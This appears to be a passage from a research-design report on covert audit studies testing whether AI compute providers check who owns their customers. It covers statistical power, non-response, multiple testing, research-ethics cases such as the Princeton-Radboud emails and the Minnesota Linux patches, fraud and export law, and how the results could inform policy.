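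The weak point is the assumption that a quarter of pairs differ. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, warn that researchers can seldom know this share in advance. That share depends on how consistently each provider treats the two companies, which can be expressed as a correlation. The correlation is 0 if a provider's answer to one company doesn't help predict its answer to the other, and 1 if the two answers always match. With rates of 50 and 35 percent, a quarter of pairs differing implies a correlation of about 0.52.

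That may be optimistic. *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (Lahey and Beasley, 2016) gives default values of 0.10 to 0.30 for researchers without pilot data. At those values the study would need between 123 and 156 pairs. If the answers were unrelated, half the pairs would differ and the study would need 173. Pairing would then save no emails, though it would still halve the number of providers. Compute providers may well be more consistent than the defaults suggest, since many presumably answer from a template. A pilot with 20 providers would give only a rough idea of how consistent they are, so planning for at least 140 complete pairs would be prudent.

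Lahey and Beasley's main concern with matched pairs is that a firm that sees both applicants may compare them and treat them more alike than it otherwise would. But they accept that pairs may be the best choice when a study has to be small, and a study of compute providers does have to be small.

If every provider's outcome counts, including no reply, the study has about an 89 percent chance of detecting the example's ten-point gap. The proposed check that uses only the first email to each provider has a 34 percent chance of detecting the same gap, so a non-significant result from that check is little reason on its own to distrust the full result.

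### When providers don't reply

A pair is complete only if the provider answers both companies. Suppose 40 percent of providers answer any given email. If the same providers answer every time, 200 providers yield 80 complete pairs. If replies are independent, 16 percent of providers answer both companies, yielding 32 pairs. The table uses the earlier 15-point gap and assumes that a quarter of complete pairs differ.

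| Share of providers that answer both | Complete pairs from 200 providers | Power | Providers needed for 85 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 92% | 142 |
| 40% | 80 | 78% | 213 |
| 30% | 60 | 65% | 284 |
| 16% | 32 | 39% | 532 |

Counting a provider that does not reply as one that did not check hardly changes the power of the paired design. Power is 77 percent instead of 78 if the same providers always reply, and 40 percent instead of 39 if replies are independent. With separate groups, counting non-replies this way raised the required sample by almost half, and pairing avoids most of that increase.

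Reminders and believable emails are worth as much effort as a longer list of providers. Raising the share of providers that answer both companies from 30 to 40 percent adds as many pairs as finding 67 more providers.

### Writing to the same provider again

Researchers who run out of providers could write to each one more often, but a third email to a provider with a fixed policy reveals little. Lahey and Beasley adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of approaches per provider and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same provider. Dividing the total number of approaches by the design effect gives the number of independent approaches that would estimate the overall rate just as precisely.

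With three approaches to each of 200 providers and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the 600 approaches are equivalent to about 273 independent ones. The margin of error, meaning the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95 percent confidence interval, is at most 5.9 points, compared with 4.0 points for 600 independent approaches. At a correlation of 0.2, the same 600 would be equivalent to about 429. Sending more emails to the same 200 providers soon adds little information, and each email increases the risk that a provider notices the study. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 333 independent approaches.

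The more consistently each provider behaves, the less a second email to it adds to the estimate of the overall rate, but the easier it is to detect a difference between the two buyer companies. In an example in the Stata manual, a study with 100 pairs has a 35 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap when the correlation within pairs is 0.2, and an 87 percent chance when it is 0.8. So a study meant mainly to estimate the overall rate should use additional emails to reach new providers, while one meant mainly to measure the gap should email each provider from both companies.

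### Testing half of a small market

The same number of tests gives a more precise estimate in a small market because it covers a larger share of the providers. If a country has thousands of providers and researchers test 100 at random, the margin of error for a rate near 50 percent is 9.8 percentage points. If the country has only 200 providers, the finite-population correction multiplies that margin by √[(200 − 100) ÷ (200 − 1)], or 0.71, which reduces it to 6.9 points.

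This correction can decide whether a market passes a test. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 20 percent of providers make offers without an identity check, and researchers find such offers at 15 of the 100 providers they test. Only the upper limit matters here, so the calculation adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, as New Mexico's *Annual Synar Report* does for illegal tobacco sales. The market fails without the correction, because the upper limit is 20.9 percent, but passes with it, because the limit falls to 19.2 percent.

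The correction assumes that each provider has one fixed answer, so testing all 200 would reduce the margin of error to zero. That is reasonable for sign-up pages but too small a margin for sales teams, where the answer can depend on the salesperson. The correction also doesn't apply when comparing results for two buyers who contact separate groups of providers, because chance still decides which provider hears from which buyer. Pashley and colleagues base their calculations on that random assignment, so their method doesn't require the firms to be a random sample.

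The correction also assumes a complete list of providers. In the Synar program, American states make unannounced inspections of tobacco sellers. SAMHSA, the federal health agency that runs the program, tells states in its *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program* to use a list that covers at least 80 percent of outlets and to complete at least 90 percent of their inspections. Nobody knows what share of compute providers the commercial directories cover. If unanswered emails counted as incomplete, an email study would fall far short of 90 percent, and the uncertainty about providers that didn't reply would be much larger than a margin of seven points.

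### Five clean results

Five approaches in which a provider makes the check each time are weak evidence that it does so reliably. If it skips the check in a share *f* of all approaches, the chance that it makes the check five times in a row is (1 − *f*)⁵, which is still about 5 percent when *f* is 45 percent. Five such results therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 45 percent. Ruling out a rate above 10 percent would take 29 such results in a row, and a sales team would probably notice the study long before then.

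The same calculation applies to a group. If 30 providers drawn at random from a large market each pass one test, up to about 10 percent of the market could still be failing. Dividing three by the number of clean results gives this upper limit approximately.

Rankings based on a few emails to each provider would mostly reflect chance. Suppose that all 200 providers are equally careful and each skips the check 30 percent of the time. After five approaches to each, about 34 providers would have a perfect record, and about six would have failed four or five times. A newspaper would praise the first group and criticize the second for a difference due entirely to chance.

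Much larger samples don't fully solve this. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) used an experiment that sent up to 1,000 job applications to each of 108 large American employers, and graded 97 of the 108 on how they treated Black applicants. They wanted at least 80 percent confidence before placing one firm above another, and by that standard they could separate the firms into only three grades, with two firms in the worst. The estimated rank correlation between the grades and the firms' true order was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. It is low partly because the method leaves firms tied when it cannot separate them, which seems right when a mistake could damage a company's reputation.

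Adding information about each firm's industry raised the correlation to 0.46. Researchers could similarly report results by type of compute provider, but these would also be imprecise. The estimate for the 29 marketplaces in the example study would have a margin of error of about 15 points, even after the finite-population correction.

### Several questions, one sample

The response scale has seven outcomes. Researchers could test each one for a difference between the two companies at the 5 percent significance level. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30 percent. With 20 tests, it would be 64 percent.

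The shell-company study by Allred and colleagues compared three emails with the placebo on five outcomes, once for all countries together and once for each of three types of country. Of these 60 comparisons, eight were significant at the 5 percent level. If none of the emails had any effect, about three would be significant by chance. Some of the eight effects are therefore probably real, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

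The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With seven tests, each result would need to be significant at the 0.7 percent level, and the number of pairs needed would rise from 85 to 136. In the lawyer experiment, the p-value for race was 0.04, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 4 percent of the time if race had no effect. The correction raises that p-value to 0.29. Pashley and colleagues think this is too strict for an exploratory study. They estimate that detecting the effect of race and two smaller effects together would take 768 lawyers without the correction and about 1,152 with it.

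Researchers would do better to choose one main outcome before the study, such as whether the provider asks who owns the company, and test it once. Lahey and Beasley also recommend enough statistical power for the main hypotheses while reporting secondary ones. Researchers can then report the other checks with confidence intervals and label them exploratory.

They should also check that the result doesn't depend on approximations designed for large samples. They can do this with a randomisation test, in which a computer randomly reassigns the treatments thousands of times and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. Young (2016), in *Channelling Fisher*, applied such tests to 53 experimental papers in economics and found that 10 to 20 percent of the significant effects were no longer significant.

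The choice of buyers matters even more than the choice of test. In the bank experiment, reminders about rules and reputation had no detectable effect, but an owner's refusal to be identified did. A study with thousands of emails can include weak treatments in case one works, but a study with 200 providers is better off testing one strong contrast, like the one in the example. If combining age and ownership doubles the gap, the required sample falls by roughly three-quarters.

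The contrast should not be too strong. Lahey and Beasley advise against signals that real applicants would not send, because firms may simply react to the oddness. A buyer who mentions money laundering would produce a large gap, but researchers would learn little from it about how providers treat an ordinary unknown company.

### How to report that nothing was found

A non-significant result may mean that providers treat the two companies alike, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. To tell which, researchers should specify in advance the smallest gap that would matter to people using the results (the smallest effect of interest). If the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within that limit on both sides of zero, they can conclude that any gap is too small to matter. The method uses a 90 percent interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each at 5 percent.

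Suppose the limit is ten points. In a study of 200 providers, 22 ask only the new company about its owner and 18 ask only the established firm. The gap is two points, with an interval from about −3 to 7, so the researchers can report that any gap is smaller than ten points. In a study of 50 providers, six ask only the new company and five ask only the established firm. The gap is again two points, and neither study's result is significant, but the smaller study's interval runs from −9 to 13, so its researchers cannot rule out a gap of ten points or more.

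If the true gap were zero and a fifth of pairs had different outcomes, researchers would need about 172 pairs for an 80 percent chance of establishing that the gap is under ten percentage points. A limit of five points would require about 685 pairs. Researchers should base the limit on how the study will be used and register it beforehand. Otherwise, they could choose whichever limit the data satisfied.

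The null result in the shell-company experiment is more informative when reported with an interval than as "no significant effect". Firms asked for certified documents in 19.5 percent of 1,057 placebo approaches and 16.8 percent of 370 approaches that cited the FATF rule. The difference of −2.7 points is not significant, and its 90 percent interval runs from about −6.5 to 1. If the smallest effect of interest is five points, the experiment rules out a useful improvement from the email citing the rule, but it doesn't rule out that the email made firms noticeably less likely to ask.

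### Did company sellers become laxer?

We can conclude little from a significance test when the samples differ, as the repeat of the shell-company experiment shows. Findley and colleagues found that non-compliance with the FATF standard rose from 8.7 percent of 7,146 approaches to 10 percent of about 5,400. If we treat every approach as independent, the standard error of the change is 0.52 percentage points, so the rise of 1.3 points is significant (z = 2.5).

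But firms received about two approaches each in the first round and at least three in the second. With a design effect of 1.5, z falls to about 2.0, barely above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If answers from the same firm had a correlation of 0.6, z would be about 1.8 and the rise would not be significant.

Even a z of 5 would not show that firms had changed their behaviour, because the test accounts only for chance and the two rounds used different lists of firms. In the first-round data that Allred and colleagues analysed, firms offered to set up a company without requiring identification in 13.1 percent of approaches in rich countries and 4.8 percent in tax havens. At those rates, moving 16 of every 100 approaches from tax havens to rich countries would raise the overall rate by 1.3 percentage points without any firm behaving differently. Nothing suggests that this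 shift occurred, but a similar change in the mix of firms could have as large an effect.

A repeated study of compute providers could avoid much of this problem by retesting the original providers and reporting them separately from new ones. Researchers could then use McNemar's test to compare each provider's answers between rounds. If a quarter of the providers answered differently the second time, 85 providers with usable answers in both rounds would be enough to detect a 15-point change.

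## Is it ethical and lawful to test providers this way?

A covert study of 200 compute providers takes up the time of salespeople who never agreed to take part and believe they are talking to a customer. Many university ethics boards would probably allow it, and most of it would probably be lawful in the United States, but both depend on what the buyer says. A buyer runs little risk by truthfully asking what a provider needs from new customers, but may be committing a crime by signing a false statement about who will use the chips.

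### The argument for deceiving sellers

Allred and colleagues defend the shell-company experiment by citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research rules. They read it as allowing researchers to deceive people only if the burden is small, the benefits are large, nobody is harmed and no other method would work. Replying typically took a firm five to ten minutes, often using standard text. Nobody had data on individual firms before, and anonymous companies enable crimes that cause great suffering. The researchers anonymised the data so that no firm would be harmed by its answer. A survey with informed consent would probably have produced biased results. *Do black lives matter to employers*, a hiring experiment that Oxford University's ethics committee approved, relies on much the same conditions.

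The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from subjects only if, among other conditions, they have a plan to debrief the subjects where appropriate and to share the results with them. Allred and colleagues leave out this condition.

Their claim that the burden is low is harder to make for compute providers. If each reply took just five to ten minutes, the 2,781 replies in the first shell-company round took about 230 to 460 hours of other people's time. If compute providers answered 160 of 400 approaches and spent half an hour on each reply, they would spend 80 hours in total. But a large enquiry may need an engineer, a manager's approval for the price and a draft contract. At three hours each, the 160 replies would take 480 hours, more than the whole first shell-company round.

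A provider might also hold chips for the buyer. Keeping 64 H100s idle for a week would cost the provider about $28,500 at the price used earlier, probably far more than the salesperson's time. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by declining any reservation and withdrawing as soon as they know what the provider requires.

A common defence of these tests is that sales staff deal with unpromising enquiries every day. MIT's ethics board accepted similar reasoning for a Twitter experiment, described in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, in which the researchers compared the risks with those users would face anyway. This defence works for a short exchange of emails, but less well for a test that takes three hours of a salesperson's time, because even an unpromising real customer might have bought something.

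The study could plausibly benefit the public, since nobody has published a measurement of how often providers screen customers, but only if it is large enough to produce a reliable result. A smaller study would waste providers' time.

Deception is only partly necessary here. A researcher can read the required fields on many sign-up pages without pretending to be anyone. A regulator with the power to inspect records could check a sample of real customer files to see which documents the provider had collected. Outside researchers have no such power, and the open survey of company sellers gave different results from the covert emails. The case for deception is therefore reasonably strong for testing sales teams and weak for testing sign-up forms.

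Anonymity is also harder to guarantee in a small industry. The example study includes all seven of the largest clouds, so a finding that six of the seven asked no questions would nearly identify them. When researchers debrief a provider, they should leave out the name of the fake or real company that wrote to it, because a manager can search the inbox for that name and find the employee who let the buyer through.

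### Consent and "studying up"

Political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi argue that the old rules no longer protect people from large field experiments. Brown University's *Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (2020) summarises their essay. The Belmont Report predates the internet, and its drafters did not have experiments on huge numbers of people in mind. McDermott and Hatemi point to voter-turnout studies that altered election results, social-media studies that manipulated the moods of hundreds of thousands of users, and studies of financial assistance that left some people homeless. They want universities, journals and professional associations to write and enforce new standards, and they propose a new principle, "respect for wider communities", in Brown University's *Ethics in Field Experimentation* (2020). Straub and Burton (2025),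 in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics*, write that calls to revise the guidelines for social-media experiments have led to no lasting change.

McDermott and Hatemi's concern for people outside the study applies here, although asking a firm which documents it needs is far less serious than changing an election. If fake enquiries became common, salespeople might stop answering small unknown companies, which would hurt honest start-ups. *(Mis)Leading from Behind (the Scene)*, a World Bank blog post on deception in development research, warns that institutions with long memories may be especially bad subjects to deceive. Cloud providers would probably remember being deceived, since there are only a few hundred of them.

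Findley and colleagues defend the bank experiment by arguing that ethical judgements should give weight to the public good and to "studying up", which means studying rich and powerful actors to hold them to account. Consent rules exist largely to protect people with less power than the researcher. A bank with its own legal department needs little protection from an email, and if powerful institutions could veto research on themselves, the studies they allowed would mostly be flattering.

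This argument is persuasive for Amazon or Microsoft, but much less so for a reseller with four employees. Even at a large cloud provider, the person deceived is a salesperson with a monthly target. The argument also supports studying a company without permission better than it supports lying to it.

The American Political Science Association's 2020 principles are compatible with both positions. Under them, researchers should generally seek consent, especially when people would be likely to refuse if asked, which probably describes many providers. Researchers should also consider differences in power, and may depart from the principles if they explain why in the published work. Asiedu, Karlan and colleagues (2021), in *A Call for Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers*, propose a standard appendix for such explanations, which would cover, among other things, harms to people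 inside and outside the study. The association adds that researchers cannot leave ethical judgement to a review board. A board may decide that a study isn't research on human subjects, as university boards did with two computer-science studies from 2020 and 2021.

### The Princeton-Radboud privacy emails

In 2021 researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handled requests for personal data under European and Californian privacy law. According to Princeton University, their software searched each website for the right email address and rated how likely it was to be correct. It sent a message describing the study if the address was fairly likely to be correct, and one or more messages imitating enquiries from real users if it was more likely. The researchers also considered each website's popularity and type, to spare those with less capacity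 to answer. Princeton's ethics board decided that this was not human-subjects research. The study was about websites' practices, and the emails did not ask for personal information.

The Princeton study's emails asked for an answer within 45 days, and some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a lawyer with more than a decade in privacy law who would have needed to do research before replying. The lawyer saw the value of secret shoppers but pointed out that many small operators, not knowing the email was part of a study, would have to pay outside counsel to answer it during a pandemic.

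The team stopped sending emails on 15 December. According to Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*, Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, added a note to the project's page three days later and apologised to the recipients. The team then wrote to them again to identify the study and recommend that they ignore the earlier email. By 31 December it had deleted every response. The operators had spent time and money, and the study produced no findings about privacy practice.

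A study of compute providers could avoid the worst of this with fairly little effort. With only 200 providers, a person can check every address. The buyer can leave out deadlines and references to the law. The study would lose little, because citing rules barely changed how company sellers and banks behaved. Sending 20 first emails a week, as in the example design, would also let the researchers hear the first complaints before sending most of the emails.

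### The Minnesota patches

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, wanted to show that someone could slip a hidden flaw into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Volunteers and company employees submit small changes, called patches, which other developers review before adding them to the kernel, the core of the system. In August 2020 the researchers sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. The conference that accepted their paper, IEEE S&P (2021), later examined each patch. One was unrelated to the study and had been sent by accident. Developers rejected the three that contained flaws, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. The last was harmless, and the conference's program committee found that it went into the kernel. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming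 Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), however, none of the study's patches got past review.

The researchers consulted their ethics board only after people objected to the paper's abstract on Twitter that November. The board ruled that the work was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The committee later admitted that asking for a ruling after the experiment was a mistake. It also found that the board had not received enough detail about what the researchers had done.

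In April 2021 the same group sent patches from a different project, which were low-quality but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Developers then rechecked the university's earlier work, with 85 reviewers taking part according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper and, in a letter reproduced in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, apologised for wasting the developer community's effort "without its knowledge or permission".

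The committee judged the study against the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts the Belmont principles to computing research and adds respect for law and the public interest. It found that the study failed on consent because it violated the autonomy of people who were not its direct subjects. The study also failed on risk and benefit because a test on a simulated project would have given equal or better evidence with much less danger. Three flawed patches are a small sample, and IEEE S&P also concluded that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The conference now has an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if a university board approved the work. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) attributes part of the field's recent interest in ethics to this case.

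A KYC study doesn't add flaws to anyone's software, and a real sales team would be hard to simulate. The ban is a more relevant warning, because it applied to an entire university, including people who had nothing to do with the experiment. A compute provider that discovers a covert test could likewise close the accounts of the researchers' colleagues, who may need rented chips for their own work.

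### False statements, forged papers and export law

American wire-fraud law covers schemes to get money or property through false statements that matter to the deal. An enquiry that ends before anyone signs a contract doesn't get money or property, unless a court treats a salesperson's time as property, which seems unlikely. Renting chips under a false name is riskier, even if the researcher pays in full. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who uses a material lie to bring about a deal can be guilty of fraud without intending to cause financial loss. Researchers who want to follow some small orders through to delivery should therefore rent as themselves or through a real company.

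Forged or altered documents are never acceptable. Using a false passport is a crime almost everywhere. GAO's investigators did use forged licenses, but they were working for Congress. Using a forgery would also test whether a provider can recognise one, which is a different question.

Statements about ownership and end use need the most care. The export regulations prohibit false or misleading statements made in connection with an export or another activity they cover, including statements that reach the government through someone else. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a test buyer asks about 800 H100s in Singapore and falsely denies having a Chinese parent. The provider may rely on that answer when deciding whether to apply for a license, or repeat it to BIS. If the buyer instead falsely claims to have a Chinese parent, the provider may apply for a license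 or report the fictitious customer as suspicious. For large orders, the buyer should actually have the ownership it claims, and should withdraw if the provider asks for a signed statement.

### Terms of service after Van Buren

Opening a test account with invented details usually breaks the provider's terms of service. For years researchers worried that it was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits using a computer without authorization or beyond the authorization given. Researchers who planned to post fake profiles on job websites to look for discrimination raised the question in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a public website's terms in this way does not violate the act.

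A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money. The officer was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use parts open to them for a bad reason. It did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits, so using a test account still carries some legal risk.

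Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites should not by itself lead to charges. The department can change that policy, and the policy does not stop a provider from closing the account or suing for breach of contract. The logic of *Van Buren* also suggests that auditors should stop once a fraud filter blocks an account, because filling in an open sign-up form is much easier to defend than trying again under different details after being blocked.

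### Testing providers abroad

The law differs in other countries. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement can be a crime as soon as someone makes it, even if nobody believes it. Stopping the test early is therefore not a defence in itself. But the speaker must also intend to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it, and a researcher who only wants an answer does not intend either.

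European privacy law may be a bigger obstacle than fraud law. A salesperson's name and emails are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who collects such data directly from a person to tell that person what it is for, with no general exception for research. Researchers can reduce the problem by deleting names as soon as replies arrive, but they would need advice in each country on whether national law allows the rest. Recording a sales call without everyone's consent is a crime in Germany and can be one in California.

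In China, firms need a license to carry out market surveys for foreign organisations, and the counter-espionage law is broad. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study of internet censorship that raised concerns about the safety of users in repressive countries. A salesperson who unknowingly helped a foreign study of chip controls could face similar risks. That is a good reason to leave some countries out, even though the results would not cover them.

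### What each safeguard costs in realism

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Real companies and true statements | Removes most of the fraud and export-law risk | Fewer kinds of buyer and vaguer enquiries |
| Advance consent from providers | Gives the company's permission, though not the salesperson's | Careful providers volunteer, and some prepare |
| Government sponsorship | Can provide legal authority | Little in the emails themselves, but authority usually ends at the border |
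| Early stopping | Limits wasted time and idle chips | Later checks remain unseen |
| Compensation and debriefing | Repays the staff time | None if they come last, but providers will be alert in the next round |

Researchers who use real companies, as the bank researchers did, would still need to avoid false statements in their inquiries. A company that doesn't want to rent 64 H100s can't truthfully say that it does, but it can ask, "What would you need from a company like ours before renting us 64 H100s?" A salesperson may take this question less seriously, which could distort the overall rate of checking. The comparison between the two buyers should be affected less, because both would ask in the same words. The two-month-old company would also need a truthful register entry, and its unnamed owner would be one of the researchers.

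An email can mislead even if everything in it is true. Experimental economists have a strong norm against deception, but they do not all agree on what counts as deception, which is the subject of a survey described in the USC Schaeffer Center's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent*, an article on the ethics of design research, considers it better to leave people uninformed than to deceive them actively, and better still to get their consent. By that ranking, using real companies in the test is better than using invented ones, but it does not settle whether the test is ethical.

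Advance consent would resolve more of the ethical and legal concerns. A provider's management could agree to a test at some unannounced time in the next 18 months, much as employers approve fake phishing emails without telling staff when to expect them. But the providers that agree may differ from those that refuse, which would bias the results. Suppose 60 of 200 providers volunteer, and half of them ask about the owner, compared with a fifth of the 140 that refuse. The measured rate would be 50 percent, while the true rate across all 200 would be 29 percent. Asking a trade association to consent for the whole industry would avoid this bias, but an association cannot waive its members' legal rights, and some members might object.

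Government sponsorship helps only if the agency has the authority to permit the test. An official's informal letter of support is not enough. The European Union gives its consumer-protection agencies the power to make test purchases under a false identity, and a law could give an export-control agency a similar power to test compute providers. Sponsorship also makes the research more like enforcement, so researchers should secure the right to publish before they start.

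Stopping rules should cover the whole study as well as each exchange. Researchers could register in advance that they will pause if a provider consults a lawyer, sets chips aside or reports the buyer to the authorities. Compensating providers is affordable at this scale, since paying $100 an hour for the 480 hours in the expensive case would cost $48,000. An LWN reader suggested that the Minnesota researchers pay the reviewers in this way.

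Using real companies, making true statements and paying afterwards seem worth the cost in a first study of sales teams. The large-order test is harder to justify because it takes the most staff time and carries the greatest legal risk. It would be better for a government agency to run it, or for researchers to test only providers that have agreed to it.

### Who should see the results?

The argument from "studying up" justifies covert research as a way to hold powerful firms to account, yet Allred and colleagues justify theirs partly by promising that no firm will face consequences. Anonymous results can put pressure on an industry or its regulator, but they don't hold any particular firm to account.

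Naming lax providers would show wrongdoers where to buy. How much that would help them depends on how common lax providers are. If 30 of 200 providers always offer chips without an identity check, a buyer who tries them in random order needs about 6.5 approaches on average to find one, so a list saves little work. If only four do, the average is about 40. A published list is therefore most dangerous when few providers are lax. It is also unfair to name a provider on the evidence of only two emails, and a provider might sue for defamation if it was accused of breaking a rule when it had only skipped an optional check.

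Researchers should therefore publish only aggregated results, merging small groups so that readers cannot identify their members. For example, they could combine the seven largest clouds with the general-purpose clouds. Asiedu and colleagues list feedback to participants and foreseeable misuse of the findings as subjects for their ethics appendix, and both are reasons to tell each provider privately how it did before publishing anything. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it, and the same delay would suit this case. Private notice may also have some effect by itself, because a provider that has learned that its sales team never asks about parent companies will find it harder to tell BIS that it did not know.

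Researchers should give regulators the aggregate results and the method. Naming individual providers to them is harder to justify, since failing to ask a question about a small order usually breaks no rule, and providers that expect researchers to report them will be less willing to cooperate with later studies. An exception is reasonable if a salesperson knowingly offers to help a buyer hide a parent company in a covered country. Researchers should write that exception into the plan they submit to the ethics board. They should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court can order them to hand over their records. Destroying the file that links names to results would be safest, but a later study could then not compare each provider's answers between rounds. Researchers who plan to repeat the test would have to keep the file, encrypted and apart from the other data, until the last round is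 over.

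## What could the results tell policymakers?

If few providers ask a new company who owns it before renting it eight chips, a government that wants them to ask would have to pass a law or finalize the 2024 proposal. A rule already covers a company that wants to rent 800 chips in Singapore, so if few providers ask about that company's parent, the problem is enforcement.

In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) recommends that Congress require know-your-customer (KYC) checks from cloud providers, but neither side of that debate has a measurement of how many providers already ask customers who they are. If 85 percent did, a law would mainly affect the other 15 percent, and the case for it would depend on how many chips those providers had.

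### Inspections, guidance and refusals

A regulator can use differences between kinds of provider to decide where to send inspectors. For example, the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025) found that testers aged 16 to 20 could buy tobacco or vapes in 28.5 percent of the state's tobacco and vape shops but only 6.7 percent of its supermarkets. An inspector with time for 100 visits would expect to catch about 28 sellers by visiting tobacco and vape shops, or seven by visiting supermarkets. An audit of 200 compute providers would give much rougher figures for each group, so only a large gap should influence where inspectors go. A regulator that inspects only the worst group also needs a separate random sample to measure the overall rate.

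If providers check more often when an email cites the rule, guidance may be a cheap way to improve screening. The shell-company results give little reason to expect such an effect. But a customer's reminder is a poor substitute for a regulator's letter, and it risks alarming small providers, as the Princeton emails did. BIS could test guidance directly by sending it to a random half of providers and having researchers approach both halves a few months later. If the two halves behaved alike, BIS would do better to spend its time on inspections.

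A high rate of wrongful refusal suggests that tighter rules would burden honest customers, though perhaps less than it first appears. In the earlier example, providers refused the new company in 13 percent of approaches. If refusals are independent, an honest start-up that tries three providers has only about a one in 450 chance that all three refuse it, so a refusal usually just delays it. But a strict rule could make every provider demand the same document, and every provider would then refuse a start-up that lacked it.

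### Testing before and after February 2027

Researchers could measure whether the remote-access rule changes what providers do by approaching them once now and once after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing arrangements ends. In this difference-in-differences design, they would also approach providers that the rule doesn't affect, to estimate what would have happened without it. The table gives invented results for the share of providers that ask about the ultimate parent of a buyer enquiring about 800 H100s.

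| Location of the chips | First approach | Second approach | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Inside the United States | 15% | 25% | +10 points |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | +15 points |

New arrangements have needed a license since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, so the comparison would measure how providers adapt to the rule over its first few months. Some change is likely in that time, because providers have to identify their existing customers' parent companies before the February deadline and may start asking new customers about theirs.

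Some providers probably began asking before November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was coming. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also reminded exporters in May that a separate license requirement, dating from November 2023, depends on the buyer's ultimate parent. Any provider that had already tightened its checks would make the rule's effect look too small. Researchers could partly solve this problem for sign-up pages by checking web archives for the fields required before the rule came out, but no archive records what a salesperson would have asked.

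The design's main assumption is that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Several things could break it.

- A provider with data centers in both Texas and Malaysia may use one form for all its customers. The comparison group would then change too, and the estimate would be too low.
- Providers in the five countries where chip imports now need a license, such as Malaysia and Singapore, may check more because of conditions on those licenses. That would make the control on remote access look more effective than it is, so researchers should analyse data centers in other countries separately.
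- BIS may change the rule after comments close on 19 January.
- A chip shortage may be worse in one group, so that more of its providers stop replying.

With only two rounds of audits, researchers can't check whether the groups' results were already diverging before the rule took effect. They could at least look at something the rule should not affect, such as whether providers ask for a telephone number. If the share that ask also rose much faster abroad, researchers should distrust the main result.

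Researchers could also use small orders as a comparison group by asking the same foreign data centers about eight chips and about 800, which would remove differences between countries. But if BIS counts all covered customers together, even an eight-chip order can matter under the rule, and a provider may ask every customer the same questions for simplicity. An effect that appears against both comparison groups would be more convincing than an effect against only one.

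The market may be too small for this design to detect anything but a large effect. If 40 providers in each group answer both times, and 35 percent of the foreign group and 20 percent of the American group change their answer, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 points. The study would then have 80 percent power only for an effect of about 31 points. Detecting the 15-point effect in the table would take about 167 providers answering both times in each group. Testing sign-up pages avoids the problem of providers not replying, but it reveals little about large orders. Time is also short, since few university researchers could get ethics approval and finish a pilot before February. A government agency would be better placed to run the large-order test, for the legal reasons given earlier.

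### Why a count of providers can mislead

A buyer needs only one willing provider with enough chips. Ramzanali reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers. A simple count of providers gives each of these companies the same weight as a reseller with a few dozen chips.

Suppose a market has 200 providers. The seven largest each have 10 percent of the chips, and the other 193 share the remaining 30 percent equally.

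| Providers that ask about the owner | Share of providers | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|
| The seven largest and half of the others | 52% | 85% |
| All except the seven largest | 96.5% | 30% |

A journalist who saw only the share of providers that ask who owns a buyer would prefer the second market, even though a buyer there could rent most of the chips without naming its owner.

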